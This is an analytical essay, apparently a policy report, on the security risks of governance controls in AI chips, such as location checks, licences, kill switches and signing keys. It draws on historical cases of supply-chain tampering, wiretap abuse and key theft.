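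The pagers carried the name of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said it hadn't made them and that BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had a licence to use its brand. The Hungarian government described BAC as a trading intermediary with no factory in Hungary. The walkie-talkies carried the name of Icom, a Japanese maker that said it had stopped producing that model about ten years earlier.

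Hezbollah had used the pagers for some months. The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the altered walkie-talkies had been in Lebanon since 2015, and that Israel had used them to eavesdrop on Hezbollah for nine years before it detonated them. If so, the walkie-talkies had two hidden functions, and the eavesdropping gave no warning of the explosives.

Reuters reported that Hezbollah checked the pagers when they arrived and found nothing suspicious, and that the operation's planners had created a false online history for the product. The Gold Apollo brand name was genuine but didn't show who had built the pagers. A more thorough buyer might have asked Gold Apollo which factory had made them and insisted on visiting it.

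AI chips can reach buyers through a similar supply chain, though nobody has suggested that a chip could injure people in this way. A buyer in Malaysia who orders a server with Nvidia chips may never deal with Nvidia. Attestation gives that buyer one protection that Hezbollah lacked, because the buyer can verify that Nvidia issued the chip's key. The buyer can't use it to verify who assembled the rest of the server.

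### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards while subcontractors in China were making the boards for Supermicro, a Californian company. According to the article, the servers had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm, which tested a sample of its boards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg didn't retract the report, and in 2021 it published a longer one with further claims, which Supermicro also rejected.

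No one has publicly produced an altered board. This is strong evidence against a widespread compromise, because many companies owned these servers and had reason to inspect them. It is weaker evidence against an operation aimed at a few buyers, since inspecting a sample of servers could easily miss a handful of altered boards, and a company or intelligence service that found one might keep quiet. But the burden of proof is on Bloomberg, which hasn't met it publicly.

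Supermicro's share price fell by about 40% on the day the article appeared. An American chip maker could suffer similar losses if foreign customers believed a false accusation about its products, and it would find it just as hard to prove that a hidden function didn't exist.

### From design to delivery

An AI chip passes through many more hands than a pager does. Different people could alter it at each stage, and the number of buyers affected would depend on the stage.

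A change made during design affects every chip of that model. Crypto AG is the closest precedent, because the weakness was part of the product its engineers were told to build. A hidden function would need little space in a modern chip. Each of Petrie's proposed security blocks, for example, would use only one two-millionth of the H100's transistors. Reviewers would have to find an unwanted function of that size among circuits from many teams, often including other companies that sell ready-made parts of a design. But someone on one of those teams might notice it, as Crypto AG's engineers did.

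Nvidia doesn't make its own chips. It sends the finished design to a contract manufacturer, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon using patterned plates called masks. One set of masks prints many chips, so a change to the masks would affect all of them, even if Nvidia's own files were unaltered. Detecting the change would require comparing the finished chip with the design, and Baker and colleagues list that comparison among the unsolved engineering problems.

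Ansari argues that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies dominate chip manufacturing, because a government can then reach nearly every advanced chip through them. An intruder or a hostile government could exploit the same concentration.

During packaging, workers join the processor to memory chips from other suppliers. Other companies then mount the package on a board and install it in a server. Bloomberg's disputed report concerned this stage. A compromised subcontractor could affect everything from its production line, but not the same chip assembled elsewhere. The GPU's attestation would help only to a limited extent, because it covers the GPU and its firmware but not every other component on the board.

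A new design affects only future chips, but a signed firmware update can also reach chips that customers bought years ago. The maker could sign a special version for one customer, much as Crypto AG made different machines for different governments. If the maker publishes the hashes of its approved firmware, customers can use attestation to check that they are all running the same version, but not that the version is harmless.

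Interception during shipping affects the fewest buyers, because someone has to find, open and repack each shipment. Attestation is most useful at this stage. A substitute chip wouldn't have the right key, and altered firmware would produce the wrong hash. An implant elsewhere in the server might still go unnoticed, because the GPU itself would still pass attestation.

The number of altered chips also determines how a buyer should look for them. Suppose a buyer receives *N* chips, of which *k* are altered, and examines *n* of them at random with a test that never fails. If the buyer examines only a small part of the shipment, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is roughly

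1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

If a shipment of 10,000 chips contained 10 altered ones, a buyer who examined 100 chips would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to examine about 2,600. If the examination destroyed the chips and each cost $30,000, the buyer would lose about $78 million worth of chips.

If every chip were altered at the source, examining one would be enough, as long as the buyer could recognise the alteration. That would be harder without a clean chip for comparison. The Swiss signals office had this difficulty with its single Crypto device. Comparing chips from different shipments can help a buyer detect interception, but checking a suspect design requires the maker's documents or an insider willing to talk.

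A compromise at the source is also riskier for whoever is behind it, because every chip sold contains the alteration and any buyer might find it and publish it. The NSA's interceptions left only a few altered devices, in the hands of the people it was spying on. An agency that wanted access to one data centre would have good reason to prefer interception, but a government that wanted to be able to disable a rival's entire stock of chips would need a change in the design or the firmware.

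### What an expected control could hide

A governance control could make a hidden function harder to notice, because the buyer would already expect the chip to do some unusual things. Suppose a buyer in Indonesia agrees to location checks. The chip then holds a private key that the buyer can't read, and regularly exchanges messages with a server abroad. Either would normally be a reason to investigate, but because the buyer has agreed to the checks, its engineers would probably put the traffic on a list of approved connections and stop looking at it.

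ANOM's users were in this position because they had bought a phone for sending encrypted messages, so encrypted data leaving it gave them no reason for suspicion. Crypto AG's customers likewise received the encryption they had paid for, but with a weakness built into it. Both makers gave a true but deliberately incomplete description of what their product did.

How much a control could hide depends on its design. Offline licensing does little to hide a secret transmitter, because the owner can block all of the chip's outgoing traffic. But the owner has accepted that the chip will slow down or stop without a valid licence, so a second, secret way of stopping it might look like an ordinary fault in the licence check. The agencies behind Crypto AG similarly wanted any weakness that a customer found to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

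A location check has to send messages, but these can be short and have a fixed format, which leaves less room for other data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends much more. Customers can read the source code of its agent but not all of the firmware underneath, so they have to trust Nvidia about what the chip does.

On the other hand, a dishonest maker doesn't need a governance control to hide something. AI chips already run firmware that their owners can't fully inspect and accept updates signed by the maker. Crypto's compromised machines had no declared control. Refusing a location check would remove one possible hiding place, but a buyer who thinks Nvidia would betray its customers has as much reason to distrust the chips Nvidia sells today.

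A declared control may be more dangerous when the maker is honest. The control adds circuits, keys and code that other people can attack or misuse, and a government that has persuaded a maker to add one function may find it easier to ask for another. The ANOM and Crypto cases don't help measure that risk, because the people in charge of both products intended to deceive from the start.

### China's accusation over the H20

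The H20 is a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed so that it could keep selling to China under US export controls. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain the alleged security risks of backdoors in the H20.

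The regulator claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, and it demanded documents from the company. It could also point to the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May. But a proposal to add a function to future chips doesn't show that existing ones have it, and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted that no public evidence supported the accusation.

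Nvidia replied within days with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had none of the three and argued that building them in would help hackers. The reply included no test results, design documents or independent review of the H20, so readers had only Nvidia's word to weigh against the regulator's.

Both sides had other reasons for what they said. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and alarm about American ones would encourage that. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake and was arguing against tracking requirements under discussion in Washington. These motives justify discounting both statements, but they don't show which was true.

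The Chinese government continued to discourage companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. These steps cost Nvidia sales but did not settle whether the H20 had a backdoor. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, which shifted attention away from the H20.

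Nvidia's position on tracking has also changed. In his denial, Reber distinguished hardware backdoors from "optional software features, controlled by the user". Fleet Intelligence fitted that description until November 2026, when Nvidia announced that many foreign customers would have to use it.

This requirement gives foreign buyers a reason to doubt how long a maker's assurances will last. It isn't evidence that the H20 contained a hidden tracker, because customers know about the software and install it themselves.

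Nobody has proved that any H20 had a backdoor, a remote kill switch or a hidden means of reporting its location. Nobody has proved that the chips had no such functions either, and that would be much harder to prove. If Chinese engineers found a hidden function, they could publish their findings, and laboratories elsewhere could repeat the test on other H20s. If they searched and found nothing, they could say only that they hadn't found one. The Swiss signals office reached roughly that conclusion about its Crypto machine in 1983.

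## Official access used by intruders

A product whose functions are all disclosed can still put its owners at risk, because an intruder may take over a function meant for the authorities. The clearest examples come from telephone networks. Most governments require phone companies to be able to tap a customer's line under a court order, so the equipment contains wiretap functions known to the maker, the phone company and the government. Intruders used those functions in Greece in 2004 and reached similar systems in the United States about twenty years later. Between the two incidents, someone altered a suspicious piece of code in firewalls made by the American company Juniper.

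### The Greek wiretaps

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed software in the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. Switches are the computers that connect calls. The software used their wiretap functions to send copies of calls to other mobile phones, where the intruders could listen. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony, technical documents and interviews.

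Vodafone had never bought the wiretap option, but Ericsson, the Swedish maker of the switches, had included the code that carries out wiretaps in an upgrade in early 2003. The upgrade did not include the separate program in which an operator enters and records each order. Vodafone therefore lacked the records an auditor could have compared with the taps running in a switch to find any extra ones.

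The discovery was an accident. On 24 January 2005 a switch began logging failed deliveries of some text messages, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. On 4 March, almost seven months after the break-in, Ericsson told Vodafone that it had found unauthorised software. Vodafone removed it four days later, which probably warned the intruders before anyone could trace them. The next day the company's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, died in an apparent suicide, though nobody has established a link to the break-in.

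Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. An upgrade that July wiped access logs, and the company destroyed one site's visitor books under its normal retention policy. Greece's communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote, nobody knew who the intruders were or how many calls they had recorded. In 2015 The Intercept, citing a former US intelligence official, reported that American agencies had set up the taps with the Greek government's agreement, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics, and had kept using them afterwards. No court has confirmed this. If the report is true, Greek officials approved the access that someone later used against their prime minister.

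In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal*, Bellovin (2007) concluded that logs matter even when engineers don't keep them for security reasons. The unused wiretap code is just as relevant to AI chips. A maker that sold one design worldwide might include a licence check that only some countries switched on. Every chip would still contain the check, and it might go unmonitored in the other countries.

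### Juniper's firewalls

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls filter the traffic entering an organisation's network and encrypt the traffic between its offices. In December 2015 Juniper announced that a review of its own code had found unauthorised additions to the firewalls' operating system. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) examined the two resulting vulnerabilities. One let an outsider log in as an administrator, and the other let someone who had recorded encrypted traffic read it.

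Encryption depends on random numbers that outsiders can't predict. Juniper's firewalls used a generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted as a standard. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever chose one of its built-in constants could also keep a secret that let them predict its output. Juniper used its own constant and added a second safeguard, but the second safeguard didn't work.

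*On Juniper backdoor* (Green, 2015) describes how someone altered the code again in 2012. The rest of the mechanism was already there, so this second party only had to replace a few constants to make the encryption breakable. The change would also have locked out anyone who held a secret matching the old constant. Juniper did not find the alteration for more than three years.

Nobody knows how many organisations lost data. When the news broke, security researchers counted about 26,000 NetScreen devices that accepted remote logins from the internet, but this is only the number that might have been exposed to the first vulnerability. Reading recorded traffic leaves no trace on a firewall, so victims of the second vulnerability may never find out. Juniper released repaired software at once and promised in January 2016 to replace the generator, but declined to say more about the break-in.

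In 2020 Juniper told members of Congress that it had added Dual EC at the request of a customer it didn't name. Bloomberg reported the following year that the customer was the US Department of Defense and that a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government had altered the constant. But nobody has shown that any official held a secret for the original constant. One party clearly exploited a weakness that another had introduced, but this is only a possible case of official access.

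### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese government hackers, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several carriers and might have reached the systems that handle those orders. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed much of this in November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests.

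By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine American carriers among the victims. In August 2025, the FBI said the campaign had reached 80 countries and at least 200 American organisations. In an advisory that month, the United States and a dozen allies traced the hackers' activity back to at least 2021, about three years before the public learned of it. China denies responsibility.

A 2022 report by the government's cybersecurity agency warned officials of "perilous" weaknesses in the country's phone networks (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The government withheld the report from the public (iTnews, *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*). In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the wiretap law requires carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

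In the latest official findings, the bipartisan report *Stranger Pings* (2026), released in August by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that three Chinese phone companies, China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, still had extensive operations in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the three kept equipment, space in data centres and connections to other networks, and that one of those networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the carrier took part, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks. Chinese experts call the claims baseless in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's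 state-run Global Times.

The public still doesn't know which wiretap information the hackers copied. China could have learned from a list of tapped numbers which of its agents the FBI was watching. No one has shown that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. Cisco, whose equipment many of the carriers used, found that they mostly got in with stolen login details. The case is good evidence that intruders value wiretap systems once inside a network, but weaker evidence that such systems make a network easier to enter.

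### The argument from history

After the Greek case, the cryptographer Matt Blaze argued that wiretap interfaces become inviting targets for abuse, as Spinellis recounts in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*. Critics of chip controls make a similar argument:

1. Intruders have exploited built-in access before.
2. Controls in AI chips are built-in access.
3. Therefore intruders will exploit controls in AI chips.

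The Greek case is enough to establish the first premise, and Salt Typhoon supports it. But a few examples don't justify the prediction in step 3, because they don't show how often exploitation happens.

The known cases are also a biased sample, since they include only break-ins that somebody discovered and made public. Vodafone found its intruders because of lost text messages. Without that fault, the taps might have run for years and never entered the record, so the true number of cases is probably higher. The known cases can also make break-ins seem more common among phone companies than they are, because hundreds of these companies have wiretap functions and the ones that intruders never touched get little coverage.

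An invented example shows how little the public record can settle. Let *N* be the number of phone companies with wiretap functions, *T* the number of years they have had them, *p* the chance that intruders exploit one company's functions in a given year, and *q* the chance that the public ever hears about it. The expected number of known cases is

K = N × T × p × q

Suppose there are 20 years of records for 1,000 companies, with ten known break-ins. If *p* is a company's yearly chance of a break-in and *q* is the share of break-ins that become public, then *p* × *q* is 10 / 20,000, or 0.05%. If every break-in becomes public, *p* is also 0.05%, and a company has about a 0.5% chance of a break-in over ten years. If only one in ten becomes public, *p* is 0.5% and the ten-year chance is nearly 5%. Nobody knows *q*, so we can't tell from the ten known cases which figure is closer to the truth.

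Even an accurate average for phone companies might be a poor guide to chips. A foreign intelligence service would gain far more from a system that could stop or locate a large share of the world's AI accelerators than from a typical phone company, so attackers would try harder. But a chipmaker could design and guard one new system more carefully than hundreds of carriers guard their old equipment. These differences make the overall risk hard to estimate, and the second premise matters more for deciding which controls to build.

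That premise gives one name to very different functions. A wiretap function is designed to deliver the content of conversations to whoever operates it, while a location check needs only a signature from the chip. An intruder who controlled the landmark server could repeat the challenge and learn roughly how far away the chip was, but couldn't use the server to get the owner's data or models or to stop the chip. To do more, the intruder would need a separate flaw in the code that handles the messages. Any software that accepts messages from outside can have such flaws, but they are mistakes that the maker can fix.

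A kill switch is much closer to a wiretap. Its intended function is itself the harmful action, and anyone with the right credentials can use it remotely on many machines at once. The attack on Viasat's modems worked this way, although it used an ordinary management function that no government had required.

The Greek intruders could listen for months because nobody noticed the wiretaps, but a chip's owner would notice at once if a kill switch stopped the chip. An intruder could therefore expect to use a kill switch only once or twice before its operators cut off access, and might save it for a crisis. Years without any sign of abuse would then be weak evidence that the control was secure.

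### Nvidia's case and the replies

In an August 2025 post, Nvidia denied China's accusation over the H20 and argued against kill switches. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia was also answering Americans who wanted such switches in exported chips. Nvidia says its processors are used in hospital CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It argues that good security combines several safeguards so that no single failure can shut down a system, whereas a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure. It calls such a switch "a gift to hackers" and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

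Much of the post is about controls that work without the user's knowledge, which few supporters of chip governance want. Its examples also go beyond the proposals, since export rules for advanced AI chips don't cover a scanner's ordinary graphics processor. But the argument about a single point of failure also applies to disclosed controls. Ericsson told Vodafone in writing that the upgrade contained wiretap code, and a published law requires American carriers to have wiretap systems, but intruders got into both.

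Nvidia's firmware-signing key is also a single point of failure, but Nvidia accepts that risk because it needs the key to update its chips. A stop command would add to the danger, because a data centre's owner can usually decide when to install new firmware but would have no chance to examine or delay a stop command.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to the Chip Security Act's location requirement as well as to kill switches. Makers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an intruder who found a flaw in the location mechanism might be able to locate chips in sensitive military, government and business systems. Attackers could also get in through the mechanism and disable the chips. Even if Congress or the Commerce Department later improved the requirements, older chips might keep their flaws for as long as anyone used them.

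The Center also warns that the mechanisms would need extra components and power, which could slow AI development and push foreign buyers towards Chinese suppliers. This warning may be true of a sealed enclosure or a second processor, but it is less convincing for timing checks, which IAPS thought would probably need no new hardware.

In a defence of the bill against Nvidia and other critics, CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, recommends timing checks that makers could add through a software update, using chips' existing attestation functions. The software could not access the owner's calculations, or slow or stop the chip, even if someone moved it. Companies would hold the location data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. For data centres with no internet connection, the bill would allow audits instead.

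Both sides cite the Clipper chip, the 1990s encryption device with built-in government access. Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy treat it as proof that such access fails. CAIS Action Fund answers that Clipper was built to let officials read private communications, while a timing check can't reveal them. This is a good answer to comparisons with Clipper, and an equally good one to comparisons with the Greek case.

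CAIS Action Fund is less convincing when it argues that timing software can't be a backdoor because backdoors are hidden and undocumented. That definition is reasonable, but it also excludes Vodafone's wiretap functions. Owners are safer with a timing check because it can do very little, and they would lose that protection if the maker later added functions to the same software.

CAIS Action Fund also says the owner would control the software. It could still be used to catch dishonest owners if the chip itself signs the reply. An owner could switch the check off and the chip would keep working, but the missing replies would give officials a reason to ask questions. An intruder who blocked the replies might cause an honest owner to be inspected, but couldn't interrupt the owner's work.

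The strongest remaining objection is the Center's point about sensitive locations. Keeping the data with companies protects owners from routine government surveillance, but intruders could still get the data, since they have broken into companies as well as governments.

### Nvidia's change of position

In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require many foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's argument against kill switches. Customers know about the software, which only collects data, including where their chips are, and Nvidia mentioned no remote shutdown when it announced the requirement.

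The requirement is harder to reconcile with the 2025 post's defence of optional, user-controlled software. A cloud company consents less freely if it must install the software to keep buying from the dominant supplier. The post also criticised the Clipper chip for creating "centralized vulnerabilities". Nvidia now collects data on the identity and location of many companies' chips in its own cloud service, which creates a different kind of central target.

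Nvidia also used to be more cautious about the software's purpose. In December 2025 it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A year later Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to fight smuggling.

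Nvidia's public position on the problem had also changed. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, another CAIS Action Fund page, quotes Jensen Huang's earlier claim that there was "no evidence" of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A company that accepts that smuggling happens has a new reason to track its chips. Political pressure may also have mattered, since Nvidia announced the requirement the week Huang testified to Congress.

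Nvidia can still consistently oppose kill switches, but its own requirement makes it harder to argue that all remote checking is an unacceptable security risk. Foreign customers may also notice that the same announcement created a team to work with the US intelligence community. There is no indication that the team will have access to Fleet Intelligence data, but customers worried about who might see their data now have to consider lawful requests from the US government as well as intruders.

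### What an intruder would gain

Someone who breaks into the system that runs the controls might want to get information or cause damage. How much of each they could do depends on the control.

| Control | What an intruder could learn | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Roughly where each chip is, and who owns it if the records include names | Falsify records, so that an honest owner looks like a smuggler or a missing chip looks present |
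| Usage reports | How much each site computes, and when | Hide a large training run, or make an honest company appear to have broken a limit |
| Expiring licence | Which chips are in use, from their renewals | Keep unlicensed chips running, or slowly stop licensed ones by blocking renewals |
| Remote stop command | Little, unless the system also stores an inventory | Stop many chips at once |

Usage reports could be valuable to a competitor. If a company's chips suddenly became busy and stayed busy for two months, an intruder could guess that the company was training a large new model and roughly how large it was. CAIS Action Fund acknowledges that the data on power use that companies already collect could reveal training schedules, and argues from this that location data is comparatively harmless. That is fair, but it also means that Fleet Intelligence may already hold more sensitive information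 than the Chip Security Act would require.

A database listing where the world's AI chips are would interest several kinds of intruder. A foreign government could use it to estimate a rival's computing power or choose targets for sabotage. A smuggler could look up which chips officials had marked as suspicious and move them before an inspector arrived. Thieves could look for small sites with valuable hardware and little security.

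How much intruders would learn depends on what the database contains. CAIS Action Fund estimates that timing alone places a chip only to within about 50 miles, which isn't enough to identify a building. The sensitive part would be the register of each chip's expected location, with street addresses and owners' names, which officials need to check the timing results against. CSET's proposal to make one body responsible for that register would help investigators find missing chips, but it would also put the information most useful to intruders in one place.

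A stolen register would be less useful for finding the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s can draw 7 megawatts for the chips alone. Companies often announce such projects, and satellite images and planning records can reveal many of the rest. The register would add more about small sites, about who owns the chips inside a shared building, and about military or government buildings whose purpose isn't public.

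The operator could limit the damage by storing less. To enforce an export rule, it may only need to record that a chip answered from within a permitted region on a given date, and it could keep the addresses on a separate system with no internet connection. Leaving the records with individual companies, as CAIS Action Fund prefers, would also prevent a single theft from exposing all of them. But Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so a thief who copied only its records would still learn where most of those chips are.

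## Who holds the keys

A stolen key could do more damage than a stolen register of where AI chips are, because chips and officials act on anything with a valid signature. A full set of controls would need at least five kinds of key, each giving its holder a different power.

### A separate key for each job

Each chip has an identity key for signing its attestations and its replies to location checks. The maker has a certificate key for confirming that an identity key belongs to a genuine chip, and a firmware-signing key for updates. If chips need operating licences, some authority has a key for issuing them. The landmark servers also need keys to sign their challenges, so that chips can ignore challenges from other senders, and to sign their measurements, so that officials can detect forgeries.

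| Key | What a thief could do | What a government could order the holder to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's identity key | Impersonate that chip | Keep a copy during manufacture |
| Maker's certificate key | Pass off other devices as genuine chips | Certify a false identity |
| Firmware-signing key | Sign software that every chip of a model accepts | Sign a special version for one customer |
| Licence-issuing key | Keep unlicensed chips running | Stop renewing one country's licences |
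| Verifier's keys | Forge location reports, or question chips while posing as the official server | Falsify a report, or locate chips for some other purpose |

The firmware-signing key is the most powerful, because the firmware carries out many of the other checks. Someone who can sign new firmware may be able to make a chip ignore its licence or misreport its work.

In some designs, the firmware key would also work as a licence key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that its guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it installed a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. Chips would then get security fixes promptly, but whoever held the firmware key could stop every chip within three months by not signing any updates.

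In the same proposal, the sensors that wipe a chip's secrets after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody, including the key holders, could set them off remotely.

### The Clipper chip

The US government had to choose key holders in public when it proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with built-in official access. The White House (1993) announced the plan on 16 April 1993. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that each encrypted conversation would begin with a copy of its key, itself encrypted with a key known to the government. Police with legal authority to tap the line could decrypt the copy and use it to decode the call.

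To guard against abuse, the government planned to split each chip's key into two parts, each useless without the other, and give them to separate custodians, an arrangement called key escrow. A text circulated by Godwin (1994), a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, shows that the government named the custodians in February 1994. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. According to official answers that Godwin also circulated, investigators would normally get a court order, certify it to both agencies and then combine the two parts.

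Splitting the key between two agencies would have stopped a burglar or a corrupt official at one agency. It offered less protection against a government that wanted to misuse the keys, because both agencies answered to the same president. Once investigators had combined the parts, they could also decode every other call made with that chip.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that two people could use Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access. The flaw did not weaken the encryption itself, so outsiders still couldn't listen to their calls. NIST (1994) replied that Clipper had met its basic design objective and that no other available technology combined very secure communications with lawful wiretaps. But the people the police most wanted to hear had the most reason to use Blaze's technique.

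The Clipper chip failed mainly because hardly anyone bought it. Companies didn't have to use it, and their customers could get encryption without a government-held key. Industry executives also worried that a federal standard would be the first step towards a requirement. The Justice Department was the only significant buyer, and by 1996 the proposal was dead, according to the EFF. A control on AI chips could survive being just as unpopular, because Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives and an export rule would be mandatory.

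The argument returned in 2015, when American and British leaders asked for access to encrypted messages. Fifteen cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that such access would reverse the good practice of deleting keys after use, make systems more complex and therefore less secure, and create concentrated targets for thieves. They also asked which countries would get access and who would decide.

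The point about deleting keys doesn't apply to AI chips, because a key that signs licences can't decode anyone's messages. The other objections still apply, since a licensing service adds complexity to every chip that depends on it, its key would attract the most capable thieves, and governments would have to agree on who controlled it.

### Thefts from trusted holders

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone then used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian, whose users had probably encountered the false site.

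DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public. The fraud became public only when an Iranian user reported a browser warning at the end of August. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates. The Dutch government, which relied on them for its websites, took over the company's operations, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in secure hardware, but the intruder didn't need to steal them, because the intruder controlled servers that could request signatures from that hardware. A busy licensing service would have the same weakness. At the 23,000 signatures a second in Petrie's calculation, nobody could read the requests before the machines signed them.

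The case of Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards, is disputed. Each SIM card contains a secret key, and the customer's phone company holds a copy. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British spies had broken into Gemalto's network in 2010 and stolen large numbers of these keys, which would let them decode mobile calls without a phone company's help.

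Six days later Gemalto said the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale. Outside experts doubted that such a quick investigation could show this, and the public still doesn't know how many keys the agencies took.

Unlike a SIM card's key, which has to exist in two places, an AI chip's identity key can be kept in the chip alone. If the chip generates the key itself and never releases it, the maker has no copy that could leak. If factory equipment supplies the key, buyers have to trust that nobody kept a record of it.

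Microsoft lost a much more powerful signing key, which hackers linked to China used in 2023 to forge the digital passes that let people into their email. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips. Microsoft learned of the break-in from the State Department, whose staff had noticed unusual activity in their logs.

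The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the intrusion. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open government and business accounts too. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

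A licensing authority would also be tempted to postpone changing its key, because a mistake during the change could stop its customers' chips from working. Keeping separate keys for separate jobs is useful only if each chip rejects a key used for the wrong job.

### Legal orders

A government with power over a key holder can demand the key instead of stealing it. In 2013 the FBI was investigating one customer of Lavabit, a small American email service. A court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private key that protected the traffic of about 400,000 customers. Levison gave it up after the court began fining him $5,000 a day, and then closed the service.

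Apple received a different kind of order in February 2016, when a court told it to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's work iPhone. The phone would accept only software signed with Apple's key, so Apple would have kept the key but used it for the government. Apple refused. The FBI got into the phone another way in March and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether the government could compel a company to sign software.

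The US government could seek a similar order for Nvidia's firmware-signing key, and a secrecy rule might stop the company from telling its customers. Buying chips from a Chinese maker wouldn't remove the problem, since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Keeping the keys in a neutral country wouldn't remove it either if the company that controlled them had most of its staff and property in the United States.

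### Possible custodians

The simplest arrangement leaves every key with the chip maker, which already holds the firmware-signing key and has experience guarding it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund favours company control for location checks, partly to address fears of government surveillance. But the maker has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from customers whom an honest check might expose. The conflict is greater for licences, because the maker could lose a customer by refusing a renewal.

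A single government holding the keys would have less commercial interest in the result, and its own citizens could challenge its decisions in court, but foreign owners would have far less protection. The government could also combine powers that are safer kept separate, such as by using location data collected for export enforcement to choose which chips to shut down in a trade dispute.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the location checks, including both the landmark servers and the servers that report their results. Unlike a chipmaker, an independent operator would have no chips to sell. But DigiNotar, the certificate authority hacked in 2011, was also a third party, and auditors had approved it. The operator might also find it hard to refuse requests from the bureau that certifies it, so certification would do little to reassure a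 buyer who distrusted the US government.

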